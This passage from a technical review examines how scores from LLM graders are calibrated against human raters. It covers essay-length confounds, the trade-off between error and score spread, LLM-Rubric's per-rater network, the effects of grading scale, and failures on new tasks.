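The combination is about as close to the human scores as two raters are to each other, and it reached 0.716 with only 25 human-scored essays. But length alone beat every open-weight model, even though a word count doesn't use the rubric and would give an essay the same score if all its words were shuffled. Agreement with raters can therefore rise a lot without the grader applying the criteria any better.

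Length still correlated with the human scores at 0.64 after controlling for the median model's score. This correlation doesn't show whether the raters were rewarding better development or length itself. A better test would be to pad some essays with repetition and see whether the raters' scores go up.

Even if long essays are better, the formula adds points for length regardless of content, so it doesn't help the grader recognise a well-developed argument. A pupil with three 3s could get a 4 by stretching an essay from 450 words to 550, and pupils who knew this would probably do it. A pupil who wrote concisely would lose a point for a reason that isn't in the rubric. As in RULERS, length then acts as a substituted criterion that comes from the formula rather than the model.

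Rangel and Davalos recognise the problem, presenting the length baseline as a check on validity and warning against scoring by length when the results matter. Yet they advise schools to fit a formula that combines model scores with length. The check is more useful, because there is little evidence that a grader can judge essays if its scores agree with human raters less than a word count does.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) includes length in its calibration for the opposite reason. Graders of chatbot answers often favour long ones regardless of quality, and the calibration is meant to remove that preference. In both cases, the formula reproduces whatever relationship the human scores have with length, so its fairness depends on those scores.

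### Why stretching the scale isn't enough

Calibration without essay length lowered the best model's QWK from 0.575 to 0.538. It identified far more of the top essays but made three times as many large errors, partly because it can't distinguish between essays that the model gave the same score. Changing the 4s to 5s to recover the best essays also raises every ordinary essay that got a 4.

The other reason is statistical. Suppose a grader's scores have correlation $r$ with human scores whose standard deviation is $\sigma$. A straight-line correction can minimize the average squared error or match the spread of the human scores, but not both.

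| Aim of the correction | Spread of corrected scores | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest error | $r\sigma$ | $(1-r^2)\sigma^2$ |
| Same spread as raters | $\sigma$ | $2(1-r)\sigma^2$ |

At a correlation of 0.5, the correction with the smallest average squared error produces scores with half the raters' spread, so the scores remain compressed. Matching the raters' spread gives an average squared error of $\sigma^2$, no better than giving every pupil the average score. The median model in the essay study had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the human scores, so no correction of its scores alone can make them both accurate and as widely spread as the raters' scores.

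Published methods make this trade-off differently. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) match the whole distribution of a grader's scores to the human one, and find that calibration narrows the gap in error between small and large models. Correcting severity, however, can make compression worse. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) corrected three graders that were stricter than an expert panel. It used isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting correction that never reverses the order of two scores. This removed the average difference but squeezed the scores into a narrower range by raising them towards the maximum of 5.

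When human scores are scarce, simple corrections work best. In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), with 100 human-scored works, a linear correction was as accurate on individual items as a flexible neural one and matched the distribution of human scores better. With 1,500 works, the neural correction did better on every measure. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) fitted corrections to between 20 and 320 works, and they consistently outperformed the raw judgments.

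### LLM-Rubric: learning each rater's habits

A correction can also draw on the answers to several rubric questions. *LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) applied this to conversations in which an AI assistant gives technical support. GPT-3.5 answered nine questions about each conversation, each in a separate request. Eight covered qualities such as conciseness and citations, and the ninth covered the user's overall satisfaction. The program recorded the probability GPT-3.5 assigned to every possible answer.

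A small neural network then turned these probabilities into a prediction of how a particular rater would answer. Its first layer is

$$z=f\big((W+W^{a})\,[1;x]\big)$$

where $x$ is the list of probabilities, $f$ is a fixed function, $W$ contains weights shared by all raters, and $W^{a}$ contains adjustments for rater $a$. A second layer has the same form. The network trained first on all nine questions and then only on overall satisfaction. The training data were 741 sets of ratings by 24 people.

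On 223 conversations with real users, GPT-3.5's own answers predicted satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 4, with a typical error of 0.90, worse than the 0.82 from always predicting the average. Calibrating only the satisfaction answer reduced the error to 0.78, and using all nine questions reduced it to 0.42. With all nine questions but no adjustments for each rater, the error was 0.60, so much of the gain comes from knowing who is rating.

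The reported correlations are much less impressive, at 0.35 on these conversations and 0.40 on the simulated ones used for training. They are also hard to reconcile with the errors. On the simulated conversations, the error was 0.40, again compared with 0.82 for predicting the average, and a gap that large would normally imply a correlation above 0.85.

The method is a poor fit for marking because it is designed to predict opinions. GPT-3.5's answers about redundancy had almost no correlation with the raters' (0.03). The network raised the correlation to 0.28 by drawing on the answers to the other questions, in effect inferring redundancy from features such as citations. The method therefore has a halo effect built in. That may not matter to a company that wants to know whether users are satisfied, but a pupil should lose a clarity point because of the writing, not because the explanation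 omitted distance.

### Choosing the scale

The grading scale also affects agreement between human and model scores, and it is easy to change. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items on three scales. The table gives the intraclass correlation (ICC) between the students' average score and the models'.

| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
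|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxic statements | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chatbot conversations | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall, but the type of task mattered far more than the scale, and each task had only 25 items. The students changed scales too, so some of the differences may come from the students. Everyone could give fractional scores, so the study doesn't show how many levels a rubric should have.

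A finer scale might make calibration easier, because a program could place cut-points between scores that a 1-to-6 scale lumps together. This would help only if the model used the extra values to make real distinctions instead of returning round numbers.

### Individual errors and new tasks

Calibration can make some individual scores wrong even as it corrects the average. Suppose a grader gives ten pupils 1 out of 2 for clarity, six because of missing apostrophes and four because their explanations are muddled. If the teacher's marks show that most 1s should be 2s, calibration raises all ten scores to 2. The average is now closer to the teacher's, but the four pupils with muddled explanations have full marks for clarity.

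Adding more models doesn't help find these cases if the models make the same mistakes. In the essay study, at least two thirds of the models missed the human score by two or more points on 36 essays. Even the formula that includes length makes an error that large on 3.2% of essays, or about one pupil in a class of 30.

A person could check the doubtful scores, but the studies give opposite advice about which ones are doubtful. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues would send middling answers to a human, because their graders were reliable on very good and very bad ones. Rangel and Davalos would send the essays that get extreme scores. Different rubrics probably explain the disagreement. An answer that meets all ten items on a checklist is easy to recognise, whereas giving a whole essay a 6 is a rare and difficult judgment. Checking only the extreme scores would still miss excellent essays that the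 grader had given middling scores.

Calibration may also fail on a new task. Rangel and Davalos fitted their formula to essays on six topics and tested it on a seventh, repeating this for each topic. The average QWK was 0.74, compared with 0.58 for the best uncalibrated model. But on essays about car-free cities, the formula lowered QWK from 0.70 to 0.63. Those essays were the longest in the sample, with a median of 436 words, but their human scores were about average. The formula probably gave many of them too much credit for length. Hashemi and colleagues tested transfer only from simulated to real conversations on the same subject, and they list new subjects as untested.

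A new rubric needs a new correction, just as a new version of the model does. If a school rewrites its essay rubric to reward concise writing, a formula fitted to the old scores will keep adding points for length until the school refits it to essays that teachers have scored with the new rubric.
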